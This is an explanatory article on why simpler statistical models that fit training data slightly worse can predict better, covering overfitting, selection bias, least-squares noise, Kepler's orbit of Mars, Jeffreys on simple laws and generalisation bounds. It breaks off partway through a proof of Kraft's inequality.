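# Why a simpler model that fits its training data slightly worse can predict better

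## Training error, true risk and overfitting

Much of statistics and machine learning consists of choosing a rule based on past cases and using it to predict new ones. For example, a hospital may want to predict heart attacks from blood pressure and body weight. Choosing the rule that best matches the past cases often works, but it can fail badly, because a rule may match them more closely than a simpler rule does and still make worse predictions. Statisticians call this failure overfitting. Many methods for fitting models include some protection against it, usually by accepting a slightly worse match to the data to get a simpler model.

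The preference for simplicity is usually called Occam's razor. In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos pointed out that the name covers two ideas. One is that simplicity is a goal in itself, because people find simple models easier to understand. The other is that simplicity makes models more accurate. Domingos accepted the first idea but argued that the second is not true in general.

### Hypotheses, loss and risk

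The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the vocabulary with the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to tell good papayas from bad ones before buying. The newcomer notes the colour and softness of some papayas, tastes them, and writes down which were tasty. Each papaya is then a point, labelled "tasty" or "not tasty", on a chart with softness on one axis and colour on the other.

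A hypothesis, often called a model, is a rule that gives a prediction for every possible input. For example, "tasty if the softness and colour both lie between these limits, otherwise not" is a hypothesis once the limits have numbers, and it appears on the chart as a rectangle. A hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses a fitting method chooses from, for instance all such rectangles. The newcomer has to choose a class before looking at the data, perhaps from experience with other fruit.

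A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is in a single case. For yes-or-no labels the common choice is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The training error of a hypothesis is its average loss on the data used to choose it. Its true risk is its expected loss on a new case from the same source, which for yes-or-no labels is simply the probability that it gets the next case wrong. For a hypothesis h, a loss ℓ and training cases z₁, …, zₙ:

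training error: T(h) = [ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)] / n

true risk: R(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)], where z is a new case and E is the average over everything the source might produce.

Anyone with the data can compute the training error T(h). The true risk R(h) matters more to someone making predictions at the market, but nobody can compute it directly because the source of the data is unknown.

Training error and true risk can be very far apart. Suppose that half of the island's papayas are tasty, namely those inside a certain rectangle on the chart. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David consider a memorising rule that predicts "tasty" only for a papaya whose colour and softness exactly equal those of one the newcomer has already tasted and liked. Its training error is zero on any sample. But a new papaya practically never matches an old one exactly, so the rule predicts "not tasty" for nearly all new papayas,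 and its true risk is 1/2. A rectangle drawn slightly in the wrong place, so that it misjudges a tenth of all papayas, will typically get about one in ten of the tasted papayas wrong. It fits the sample worse than the memorising rule does, but its true risk is 0.1.

Curve fitting works the same way, except that the prediction is a number and the usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the observed value. Squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately. *Complexity Penalties in Statistical Learning*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong, fits curves to invented figures for temperature and ice cream sales. The classes are polynomials of different degrees. Degree 1 gives straight lines, degree 2 adds parabolas, and higher degrees allow more bends. The degree 15 curve ran very close to the original points but predicted new ones poorly. Degree 2 gave the lowest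 loss on new data.

Training error alone never gives a reason to prefer a lower-degree polynomial. Every parabola is also a cubic with a leading coefficient of zero, so raising the degree can only lower the training error or leave it unchanged. With n points at n different temperatures, some polynomial of degree n − 1 or less passes through all of them.

The degree-15 curve matched some noise, the part of a measurement or label that the inputs do not determine. Two days with the same temperature can have different sales, and two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different, so even the best possible rule has some true risk. More exactly, overfitting is choosing a hypothesis whose low training error comes partly from matching noise, so that its true risk is higher than that of an available alternative. Textbooks often use the word a little more broadly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David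 apply it to the memorising rule, though the tastes in that example contain no noise.

### One source for past and future cases

The definition of true risk assumes that cases come from a single source. The standard assumption is that training and future cases are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution, which covers both which inputs occur and how the labels relate to them. Statisticians call such draws "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. The distribution can have any form, and the person fitting the model need not know anything about it.

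How reasonable this assumption is depends on the problem. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) imagines an underwater camera in a river and a program that learns to pick out the pictures showing a seabass. Pictures taken a second apart may show the same fish, in which case they are not independent. If the program later runs in a murkier river, the new pictures come from a different source, and the true risk defined for the old river does not describe how well the program works there. Specialists disagree about how often the assumption holds: Sterkenburg cites the statistician Peter Grünwald, who thinks it may be quite realistic in some situations, and Glenn Shafer, who is more doubtful. Most of the theory, including the results below, depends on this assumption.

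### Why the training error of a chosen hypothesis is too low

If a hypothesis h is fixed before any data are seen, its training error is an unbiased estimate of its true risk R(h). Each training case is a draw from the source, so the expected loss on each case is R(h), and so is the expected average over n cases. The training error on a given sample may be too high or too low, but because the draws are independent, this variation shrinks as n grows.

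In the Caltech lecture *Is Learning Feasible?*, Abu-Mostafa (2012) compares estimating a hypothesis's true error from a sample to drawing marbles from a bin. Each marble is a possible input, coloured according to whether the hypothesis gets that input right. A handful of marbles gives a fair idea of the proportion of each colour in the bin. But he points out that this only checks one hypothesis, while learning means choosing one from many.

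The lowest training error among many rules has a different distribution from the training error of a single rule. Suppose a hundred rules each predict ten yes-or-no cases by flipping a fair coin. Every rule has a true risk of 1/2, and the number of cases it gets right follows the binomial distribution. If p is the chance that a single rule gets at least k cases right, the chance that at least one of the hundred does is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

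| Correct out of 10 | Chance for one given rule | Chance that at least one of 100 rules manages it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 5.5% | 99.6% |
| 9 or more | 1.1% | 66% |
| all 10 | 0.1% | 9% |

On average, the best of the hundred gets about 8.75 of the ten cases right, a training error of 0.125, but its true risk is still 0.5. The mistake is to pick the best scorer and then read its score as if it were the only one tested. The effect is stronger with a thousand coins. Abu-Mostafa puts the chance that at least one of them shows ten heads in ten tosses at about 63%.

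The bias is always in the same direction, and the proof takes three steps. Let h* be the hypothesis in the class with the lowest true risk, and ĥ the one with the lowest training error.

1. On every training set T(ĥ) ≤ T(h*), since no hypothesis in the class has a lower training error than ĥ.
2. Average both sides over all the training sets that the source might produce. The average of T(h*) is R(h*), because h* does not depend on the data. So the average of T(ĥ) is at most R(h*).
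3. R(h*) ≤ R(ĥ), since no hypothesis in the class has a lower true risk than h*.

On average, the training error of the selected hypothesis is no higher than the true risk of the best hypothesis available, and therefore no higher than its own true risk. The gap between its training error and its true risk depends on how many candidates there are and how much they differ. A hundred copies of one rule would produce no gap on average. Fitting a straight line by least squares is also a selection, from infinitely many lines.

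Selection can mislead people who don't know it took place. Abu-Mostafa describes someone who receives five letters over several weeks, each correctly predicting the outcome of a football game, and is then asked to pay $50 for the next prediction. Five games have 32 possible sequences of results, so a sender who writes to 32 people and gives each a different sequence will send exactly one of them five correct predictions.

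The remedy is to judge the chosen hypothesis on data that played no part in the choice. With enough data, one can set a portion aside, fit the model on the rest, and then measure its average loss on the held-out portion. Because the hypothesis was fixed before this test, its average loss there is again an unbiased estimate of its true risk. The winning coin-flipper will get five of ten new cases right on average.

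Held-out data no longer give an unbiased estimate of true risk once they are used to choose a model. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David fit polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 10 to one set of points and compare them on a second, the validation set. Degree 10 has the lowest training error, but degree 3 has the lowest validation error and is therefore chosen. The cubic's validation error tends to be somewhat too low as an estimate of its true risk, because the cubic was chosen for having the lowest error on those points. The effect is small with three candidates but may not be with thousands. The usual practice is therefore to split the data into a training set for fitting, a validation set for choosing among the fitted models, and a test set that stays untouched until the choice is final.

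### Approximation error and estimation error

When a selected hypothesis predicts badly, the fault may lie with the class or with the selection. The true risk of ĥ splits accordingly:

R(ĥ) = R(h*) + [R(ĥ) − R(h*)]

The term R(h*) is the approximation error, the risk that remains because even the best hypothesis in the class is imperfect. If sales rise with temperature and then level off, no straight line will follow them exactly, however many days the shop records. Defined this way, the approximation error includes the unavoidable risk from noise, though some authors subtract that part. The difference in brackets is the estimation error, the extra risk from picking ĥ instead of h* because the sample is limited. More data tend to reduce it, and a richer class tends to increase it, because with more hypotheses a poor one is more likely to fit the sample well by chance.

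An exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book illustrates the conflict with two methods of predicting heart attacks. One uses a rectangle in two measurements, blood pressure and body-mass index. The other uses a five-dimensional box that adds age, physical activity and income. The approximation error of the boxes cannot be higher, since a box with no effective limits on the three extra measurements is just a rectangle in the other two. With records on only a few dozen patients, however, the box method has many more ways to fit accidents of the sample, and the rectangle may well predict better. With a hundred thousand patients, the estimation error of both is probably small, and the extra measurements are likely to improve predictions. Which class is too complex therefore depends on how much data there is.

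The training error doesn't determine the approximation error or the estimation error. The hundred coin-flipping rules all have a true risk of 1/2, so their approximation error is 1/2 and their estimation error is zero, yet the training error of the rule that fits best is about 0.125.

### Three claims about simpler models

People who say that simpler models predict better may mean claims of quite different strength.

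The weakest claim is that a simpler model with a worse fit can have lower true risk. The example of the misplaced rectangle, which beats the memorising rule, is enough to establish it. The claim does not imply that simpler models are preferable as a policy, because a more complex model sometimes both fits and predicts better.

A stronger claim is that the simpler model has lower true risk on average, under stated conditions. The average is over the training sets that the source might have produced, and the conditions include the amount of noise, the number of cases and the shape of the true relationship. The effect of measurement noise on a fitted curve can be calculated exactly in this way. Under different conditions, such as with a hundred times more data, the more complex model may have lower true risk.

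The remaining claim is that the simpler model has a better guarantee. A generalisation bound is a theorem that, with a stated probability over the draw of the data, true risk is at most training error plus a penalty, which is smaller for simpler classes of hypotheses. The earlier of two papers titled *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) bases its case for simplicity on such guarantees. Simplicity here is a property of the class, not of any single hypothesis. A very wiggly curve chosen before the data were seen is a class with one member, so its training error is as reliable an estimate of true risk as that of a straight line chosen in advance.

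A model with a better guarantee can still predict worse. Suppose the true curve has degree 10 and the sample is of moderate size. The bound may favour a cubic because the penalty for degree 10 is still large, even though the fitted degree-10 curve already predicts better. The guarantee is useful because its limit on true risk holds whatever the source of the data, and the person choosing a model does not know that source.

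## Why fitting measurement noise makes predictions worse

If the noise is measurement error and the fitting method is least squares, a short geometric argument shows exactly how much fitting the noise worsens predictions on average. Least squares picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the difference between an observed value and the fitted model's value.

Suppose a student hangs ten known weights on a spring, from 100 grams to 1 kilogram in steps of 100 grams, and reads the extension off a ruler each time. Each reading yᵢ is the true extension under the weight xᵢ plus an error εᵢ:

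yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ

The function f is the law of the spring. The errors are independent, average zero in the long run and all have the same variance σ². If σ is 1 millimetre, a typical reading is off by about a millimetre.

Suppose for now that the law is a straight line. The student doesn't know this and tries three families of curves: straight lines, with two parameters (a slope and an intercept), polynomials of degree up to 4, with five, and polynomials of degree up to 9, with ten. All three families include straight lines, so the extra parameters can only help the curve fit the measurement errors, not the law.

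### The price of each parameter

If the student hangs the same weight ten times, the only parameter to estimate is the extension, and its least-squares estimate is the average of the ten readings. The ten errors rarely cancel completely, so the average differs from the true extension, with variance σ²/10. The average has the smallest sum of squared distances to the readings, so they lie closer to it than to the true extension, and their expected squared residual is 0.9σ². The expected squared distance from a new reading to the average is larger, 1.1σ², with σ² from the reading's own error and 0.1σ² from the error in the average.

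The same reasoning works for n readings and p parameters.

1. Treat the n readings as the coordinates of one point in n-dimensional space. The extensions that a family of curves can give at the n weights form a flat subspace with p dimensions. Least squares picks the point of this subspace nearest to the readings, which is the foot of a perpendicular.
2. The true extensions are also a point of the subspace, because the law lies in the family. Dropping the perpendicular therefore leaves the law alone and splits only the errors, into a part within the subspace and a part at right angles to it.
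3. Independent errors of equal variance have the same expected squared size, σ², along each of n perpendicular directions. The part within the subspace covers p directions, so its expected squared length is pσ². The part at right angles covers the other n − p, so its expected squared length is (n − p)σ².
4. The residuals are the part at right angles. Dividing by n gives the expected training error, σ²(1 − p/n).
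5. The part within the subspace moves the fitted curve away from the law, by an average squared distance of pσ²/n. A fresh reading at one of the same weights also has its own error, independent of the old ones, which adds σ². The expected error on fresh readings is therefore σ²(1 + p/n).

For ten readings and σ² = 1:

| Family | Parameters | Expected training error | Expected error on fresh readings |
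|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Polynomials of degree 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Polynomials of degree 9 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Each extra parameter lowers the training error by σ²/n and raises the error on fresh readings by the same amount. The degree-9 curve passes through all ten readings, so its prediction at each weight is the old reading. Its error on fresh readings is 2 because the old reading contains one measurement error and the fresh reading contains another. Curth (2024) points out in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* that any model that fits its training data exactly has an expected error of 2σ² on fresh readings at the same inputs, however many parameters it has.

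The gap between training error and prediction error, 2pσ²/n, holds even when the true law lies outside the family of models being fitted. The University of Michigan's *Mallow's Cp derivation* (2024) obtains it by expanding both squared errors and cancelling the terms they share, which leaves twice the average product of the measurement errors and the fitted values. This product averages zero for new measurements, whose errors are unrelated to the fitted curve, but not for the training data, because least squares moved the curve towards those errors. AIC and other selection rules, covered in "How much training error to accept for a simpler model", build on this gap.

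### A false line that predicts better than the true curve

Now suppose the spring's law bends slightly, so a quadratic is correct and a straight line is not. Liang's lecture notes, *Appendix for Subset Selection*, split the expected error of a family that may be too small into noise, squared bias and a term for the parameters. Per reading, these add up to σ² + B + pσ²/n. The bias at a given weight is the distance between the law and the best curve in the family, which is the one least squares would fit if the readings had no errors. B is the average squared bias over the weights.

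The line's expected error is σ² + B + 2σ²/n. The quadratic has no bias but one more parameter, so its expected error is σ² + 3σ²/n. The line predicts better when B is below σ²/n. With σ² = 1, that threshold is 0.1 for ten readings and 0.01 for a hundred.

When the bend is B = 0.05, the law is about 0.37 millimetres from the best straight line at the two ends of the range and about 0.25 millimetres in the middle, well under the 1-millimetre error of a single reading. The hundred readings in the table consist of ten at each weight.

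| | Line, 10 readings | Quadratic, 10 readings | Line, 100 readings | Quadratic, 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected training error | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Expected error on fresh readings | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.03 |

With ten readings, the student's estimate of the bend is so poor that including it makes predictions worse, but with a hundred readings it is accurate enough to improve them.

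These are averages, and the difference at ten readings is small. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the quadratic is closer to the law than the line is in about 52% of experiments. Its average is still worse because it can be only slightly more accurate than the line but can be much less accurate.

The line's slope is also hard to interpret, because the true relationship bends and has no single slope. Lecture notes from Johns Hopkins make the same point about estimating two parameters when the true model has three. The prediction may be good, but an estimated parameter no longer means what it would in the full model.

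### Flipped labels

Noise in yes-or-no labels makes predictions worse in the same way. Suppose a taster labels papayas as tasty or not tasty and gets one in ten wrong at random. A rule that correctly predicts every papaya's taste will disagree with about 10% of the taster's labels, both in the training data and in any new set. A rule that matches every training label, including the wrong ones, has zero training error.

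If a second taster with the same 10% error rate labels the same papayas, the rule that matched every old label disagrees with 18% of the new ones. In 9% of cases the old label was wrong and the new one is right, and in another 9% the reverse is true. For an error rate q, the disagreement rate is 2q(1 − q). This is twice the variance of the label noise, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 here, so it corresponds to the 2σ² of the degree-9 curve.

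The rule's accuracy on unlabelled papayas depends on how widely each wrong label affects its predictions. If the rule copies the label of the most similar papaya in the sample, a wrong label causes wrong predictions for papayas similar to it, and the error is again about 18% wherever similar papayas taste alike. If the rule makes an exception only in a tiny region around each mislabelled papaya, the exceptions do almost no harm. "When a model fits the noise and still predicts well" discusses this possibility.

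### What the calculation assumes

The errors must average zero, have equal variance and be uncorrelated, but they don't need to be normally distributed. If the student fixed the ruler 2 millimetres too low, every reading has the same error. The residuals from a line won't show this error, because the intercept absorbs it, and new readings from the same ruler won't show it either.

The fitted value must also be a linear function of the parameters, as it is for polynomials, where changing a coefficient changes the curve in proportion. The student must choose the family before looking at the readings, because picking the best-fitting of several families afterwards lowers the training error further, as it did with the coin-flipping rules.

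The assumption that matters most in practice is that the fresh readings are taken at the same ten weights. Because of it, the table above understates how much the extra parameters worsen the student's predictions at other weights. For the degree-9 polynomial, the expected squared error on a fresh reading is 2σ² at the original weights but about 39σ² at 150 grams, halfway between the two lightest, because the curve has to swing widely between the readings to pass through all of them. At 1.1 kilograms, one step beyond the heaviest weight, the error is about 185,000σ². For the straight line, it is 1.3σ² at 150 grams and 1.5σ² at 1.1 kilograms.

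Curth argues that much of what textbooks teach about complexity comes from calculations that keep the training inputs fixed, and can fail at new inputs. One of her examples is the k-nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the average outcome of the k most similar training cases. With k = 1, it fits the training data exactly. In a simulation with 100 training cases, five input variables and no noise, k = 1 is best at the training inputs, but an intermediate k is best at new ones, because the single nearest case may be some distance from the new input.

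### Comparing the residuals with the instrument error

The student usually knows σ roughly, from the manufacturer's specification or from measuring with the same weight several times, and can use it to check whether a curve has followed the noise. If σ² is 1 and a five-parameter curve leaves an average squared residual of 0.5, it fits about as closely as a correct five-parameter family should. If the average is 3, the curve is missing part of the true relationship, or the ruler is less precise than the student thinks.

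Physicists and astronomers often check a fit with a statistic called reduced chi-squared. They divide each residual by the known error of that reading, square the results, add them up and divide by n − p, the number of readings minus the number of fitted parameters. By the formula for training error, the expected value is 1 when the model family contains the true law. Researchers usually take a value well above 1 to mean a bad fit and a value below 1 to mean overfitting.

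Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior (2010) warn in *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared* that this number is much less precise than people assume. Even for the true law with its true parameters, it varies between data sets with a standard deviation of √(2/n) when the errors are normal. With 1,000 readings that is 0.045, so values between about 0.865 and 1.135 don't separate one model from another. For a line through ten readings the standard deviation is 0.5, so 0.6 and 1.4 are both unremarkable. For the bent spring, the line's expected value is only 1.06 with ten readings and 1.05 with a hundred. These values are too close to 1 for the student to notice the bend this way, although at a hundred readings the quadratic already predicts better.

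Dividing by n − p also makes sense only for linear models. Andrae and colleagues give the example of A cos(Bx + C), which has three parameters but can pass arbitrarily close to almost any set of points if it oscillates fast enough. Its number of parameters is therefore not a useful measure of how much noise it can fit.

The same comparison with the instrument error can help decide when to stop fitting. Many methods improve a solution step by step, shrinking the residuals each time. Under the discrepancy principle, which the mathematician Vladimir Morozov introduced, the method stops as soon as the residuals are down to the noise level. *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018) explains that the exact solution could itself leave residuals of that size, so there is no particular reason to reduce them further.

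In a recent example, *Three-dimensional blind deconvolution by CP-parameterized kernels*, Sanogo and Kindermann (2026) reconstruct both a sharp three-dimensional image and the blur that degraded it. After each step, they blur their current image, compare the result with the recorded image, and stop the first time the typical difference is no larger than the noise. They have no separate measurement of the noise, so they estimate it in each slice of the recorded image and use the median.

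If that estimate is too low, the discrepancy principle leads to fitting noise, and if it is too high, fitting stops before it has recovered detail that the data could support. Even with the right value, the method tends to select simpler models. If the true relationship is a straight line, a line fitted to the ten spring readings has an expected training error of 0.8σ², so someone who accepts the first curve whose error falls to σ² will sometimes choose one that is too simple.

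### Patterns in the residuals

The total size of the residuals doesn't show how they are arranged. Residuals from pure noise scatter randomly on both sides of zero. If the line misses a bend, the residuals tend to be positive at both ends and negative in the middle, or the reverse. Reduced chi-squared didn't reveal the bend in the hundred readings on the bent spring, but a student who fits the bend directly will typically get an estimate about 2.2 standard errors from zero. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) warns more generally against relying too much on a single summary number, including chi-squared.

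A real data set much like the spring example shows how much a good overall fit can hide. *Case Study — Pontius Data*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses calibration readings from about 1975 for a load cell, a device that measures force. The NIST scientist Paul Pontius recorded the deflection twice under each of 20 loads. A straight line accounts for 100.0% of the variation after rounding, and on a chart the points seem to lie exactly on it.

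But the two readings at each load allow a direct estimate of the instrument error, about 0.0002 in the units of the data. The residuals from the line have a standard deviation of 0.0022, ten times as much, and form a clear arch when plotted against load. Adding a quadratic term reduces the standard deviation to 0.000205, in line with the estimated instrument error. The line's average squared bias is roughly four thousand times σ²/n here, so the more complex model is clearly better. Once the quadratic term is included, almost all that remains to fit is error. The second reading at a load tends to be slightly higher than the first, by more than chance would easily explain, so these errors may not be fully independent.

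Residuals can also be evidence against a model that fits more closely. In 2010 one group of astronomers argued that the star GJ 581 has six planets, where others had found four, mainly because adding planets lowered reduced chi-squared. Andrae and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that reduced chi-squared fell from 3.46 with four planets to 2.51 with six. But if a model is right, its residuals divided by their errors should follow a standard normal distribution, and the four-planet model came much closer to this than the six-planet one. Neither came close enough to be true, which Andrae and colleagues thought was most likely because the six-planet analysis had assumed circular orbits when the real ones may be elliptical. Their test checks how the residuals are distributed, not how well the model predicts. To measure prediction, they recommend cross-validation, which repeats the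 held-out test with different readings left out each time.

### Kepler's eight arcminutes

Johannes Kepler faced a similar problem with circular orbits four centuries earlier, and he became famous for refusing to treat a small misfit as noise. He was trying to find the orbit of Mars from the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 18* (2025), part of Diagonal Argument's blog series on the history of astronomy, puts the accuracy available to Ptolemy and Copernicus at about 10 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) and says that Tycho's observations were rarely off by more than 4. *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017) gives an accuracy of about 1 arcminute for many of Tycho's star positions.

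Many retellings oversimplify when they say that Kepler's best circular model missed by 8 arcminutes. According to Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026), which draws on the historians Gingerich, Evans and Voelkel, Kepler started with a model in the ancient style. In it, Mars moves on a circle, with the Sun to one side of the centre and the equant, a point from which the planet appears to move at constant speed, on the other. Ptolemy had put the centre exactly halfway between the Sun and the equant. Kepler let the centre's position vary and fitted the model to four observations of Mars at opposition, when the Earth is between Mars and the Sun and Mars therefore lies in the same direction from the Earth as from the Sun.

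By his own count, Kepler needed at least seventy attempts to complete the calculation. The resulting model, which he later called his vicarious (substitute) hypothesis, matched all twelve oppositions in his table to within about 2 arcminutes. Its residuals were no larger than the instrument error, so it was a good fit by the standard described earlier.

Kepler's model was also false, because it put the Sun too far from the centre of Mars's orbit. He calculated the planet's distance from the Sun using its height above and below the plane of the Earth's orbit. These distances implied that the Sun was between 0.080 and 0.099 of the orbit's radius from the centre, but the model put it at 0.113. When he moved the centre back to the halfway point, at about 0.093, the distances fit but the directions were wrong by up to 8 arcminutes.

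*Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"* (Kepler's Discovery) quotes the passage that followed, from William Donahue's translation of the 1609 *Astronomia nova*. Kepler noted that Ptolemy had not claimed an accuracy better than 10 arcminutes, so an error of 8 would have been acceptable to him. Tycho's observations were more accurate than that, so Kepler concluded that something in the model had to be wrong. He wrote that these eight minutes "will have led the way to the reformation of all of astronomy".

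*Demonstrating the Elliptical Orbit of Mars using Naked Eye Data* (2016) connects the 8 arcminutes with an egg-shaped orbit that Kepler tried, but the quoted passage ties them to the circle with the centre halfway. A modern calculation agrees with Kepler's figure. Directions in that model differ from those in a true elliptical orbit by a term that reaches a quarter of the square of the eccentricity, in radians (eccentricity measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle). For Kepler's estimate of 0.0926, this is 7.4 arcminutes. The difference peaks near the octants, 45 degrees either side of the points where Mars is nearest to and farthest from the Sun, and changes sign from each octant to the next. The misfit therefore failed both tests, because it was larger than the instrument error and followed a regular pattern.

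Kepler kept using the vicarious hypothesis to compute the direction of Mars as seen from the Sun, which it gave to within 2 arcminutes throughout the orbit. Like the straight line through ten spring readings, it was a false model that predicted one kind of quantity well. It was useless for distances, which only a different kind of observation revealed.

It may also have helped Kepler that Tycho's instruments weren't more precise. *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) relates the argument that the observations were precise enough to rule out a circle but too coarse to show the small pulls of the other planets, which would have led Kepler astray. Nobody can test this, but an ellipse is also only an approximation, and sufficiently accurate observations differ from it in a systematic pattern.

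### Jeffreys on simple laws

Kepler gave up a model because it fitted too badly. Physicists also routinely pass over laws that fit better than the one they accept, and Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, asked what justifies this. Harold Jeffreys was a professor of astronomy at Cambridge. His example is a falling body, whose distance s below a fixed level at time t is

s = a + ut + ½gt²

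Suppose that observations at times t₁, …, tₙ agree with this law exactly. They agree just as well with

s = a + ut + ½gt² + f(t)(t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ)

where f can be almost any function, because the added term is zero at each of the observed times. At any other time the added term can take any value at all. So infinitely many laws agree with everything observed so far, nearly all of them will be wrong about the next observation, and deductive logic can't pick out the right one. Physicists choose the simplest. Jeffreys added that this understates the case, because real observations never match the simple law exactly. A polynomial with n terms does match them exactly, and physicists still prefer the simple law.

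Jeffreys held that people choose the simplest law because it is "the most likely to give correct predictions". Some of his contemporaries said that this choice was only a matter of convenience, but he replied that nobody acts as if it were. Sailors trust their ships to the planetary positions in the *Nautical Almanac*, and a town that pays for a new tramway expects the trams to move.

The spring calculation supports what Jeffreys said about the polynomial with n terms, the degree-9 curve in the table. It doesn't help choose between the simple law and the laws with an added f(t), which fit the observations exactly as well. If there is no noise, σ²(1 − p/n) and σ²(1 + p/n) are both zero, so the formulas give no reason to prefer one law over another. Jeffreys needed a further premise, and in the preface to another book, *Scientific Inference*, he took as a postulate that people can learn from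 experience and make inferences beyond it. He argued that this justifies giving simple laws a high probability.

Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, describes how later statisticians developed the idea. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys assigned simpler laws higher prior probabilities, the probabilities given before seeing the data. From the late 1970s others showed that probability theory often favours the simpler law even without this assumption. A law with more adjustable parameters is compatible with more possible outcomes, so it gives less probability to each of them, including the one that occurs.

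Fowlie works this out for Jeffreys's example, comparing a quadratic law with a cubic one on four measurements. For someone who thought beforehand that the cubic coefficient might be as large as about 50 metres per second cubed, the measurements favour the quadratic by a factor of about 120. For someone who was sure it would be far below 1, the preference disappears. The answer depends on what is falling, because a large cubic term would be very strange for a ball but might be reasonable for a fluttering sheet of paper. Fowlie also quotes the biologist Francis Crick, who thought simplicity was a useful guide in physics but a dangerous one in biology.

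Jeffreys's argument, unlike the one about the spring, concerns which law is probably true. A text from the University of Münster distinguishes penalizing complexity out of a belief that nature is simple from doing so out of a wish for simple models, without that belief. The student who knows for certain that the spring's law is bent must give the straight line zero probability of being true, but with ten readings and B = 0.05, the line is still the better choice for predicting the next reading.

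## How a generalisation bound depends on complexity

Showing that the line predicts better than the quadratic required knowing how far the law bends, which the student with the bent spring doesn't know. A generalisation bound uses only the training error, the number of cases and a measure of complexity. But it gives only an upper limit on the true risk, and that limit is often far above the actual value.

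The derivation is simplest for yes-or-no predictions, where the loss is 0 or 1. It also works for any other loss between 0 and 1, but not directly for squared error, which has no upper limit. Learning theorists usually write m for the number of training cases, called n above.

### One hypothesis fixed in advance

Suppose someone picks a rule h before seeing any data. Each training case is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability R(h), and the training error T(h) is the fraction of errors in m tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that this fraction falls below the true risk by ε or more:

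P(T(h) ≤ R(h) − ε) ≤ e^(−2mε²)

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives a short proof for yes-or-no losses. Here p is the true risk and k is the number of errors.

1. Take the quantity e^(−λk) for some positive number λ. It is large when there are few errors.
2. A positive quantity with average A reaches a value c with probability at most A/c (Markov's inequality). So an unusually small k is improbable if the average of e^(−λk) is small.
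3. The cases are independent, so this average is a product of m equal factors, (1 − p + pe^(−λ))^m, and the limit on the probability shrinks exponentially as m grows.
4. With the best choice of λ, the chance of a training error of q or less, for q below p, is at most e^(−mD), where D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Since D is at least 2(p − q)², Hoeffding's inequality follows.

The last step gives a simpler formula but a looser bound. If a rule has a true risk of 20%, the chance that it makes 10 errors or fewer in 100 cases is 0.6%. The formula with D shows that this chance is at most 2.5%, while Hoeffding's inequality shows only that it is at most 13.5%.

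Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for ε turns the inequality into a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data,

R(h) ≤ T(h) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

The penalty halves when the number of cases quadruples. For δ = 0.05, it is 12.2 percentage points with 100 cases, 3.9 with 1,000 and 0.4 with 100,000.

### Choosing from a finite list

This bound fails for a rule picked from a list because it fits well, like the winning coin-flipper. The union bound corrects for this, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent.

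With N rules on the list, allow each one a failure probability of δ/N. The chance that any of the N bounds fails is then at most δ. Replacing δ by δ/N in the formula gives

R(h) ≤ T(h) + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

for all the rules at once. Because the bound covers the whole list, the person fitting the model can look at the data first and then choose any rule on it.

Each of the hundred coin-flipping rules has a true risk of 50%. For the best of them on ten cases, the penalty is 62 percentage points. Adding it to the rule's typical training error of 12.5% gives a limit of 74%, which is correct but useless. On 1,000 cases, the best rule typically gets about 46% wrong and the penalty is 6.2 points, so the limit is about 52%.

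The penalty grows slowly with the length of the list, because the length enters the formula only through its logarithm. With 1,000 training examples, going from a hundred rules to a million raises the penalty from 6.2 to 9.2 percentage points.

The same argument limits how far a training error can lie above the true risk, at the cost of replacing δ by δ/2. If every training error on the list is within ε of the true risk, the rule ĥ with the lowest training error is nearly as good as the best rule h*:

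R(ĥ) ≤ T(ĥ) + ε ≤ T(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε

So the estimation error is at most 2ε. Sterkenburg distinguishes this guarantee from the simpler one that training error is close to true risk. The simpler guarantee is useful even if every rule on the list is poor, because we can then probably tell from the high training error.

### Unequal shares of the failure probability

The shares of δ can be unequal, as long as they add up to at most δ and are fixed before anyone sees the data. An infinite list needs unequal shares, because infinitely many equal shares would add up to more than δ, however small each one was. Langford calls the shares a "prior", in quotation marks because they can be arbitrary and don't have to reflect anyone's beliefs.

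A convenient way to set the shares is to assign each hypothesis a codeword, which is a string of 0s and 1s. The length of the codeword in bits is the description length of the hypothesis. A code, meaning the full set of codewords, is prefix-free if no codeword is the beginning of another, as with 0, 10, 110 and 111. In this code, the string 110100 can only be read as 110, 10, 0, even without spaces.

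A hypothesis with a codeword of L bits gets the share δ/2^L. In the example the shares are a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth of δ, which add up to exactly δ. For any prefix-free code, the shares add up to at most δ. This is Kraft's inequality, and *Understanding Machine Learning* proves it with a coin:

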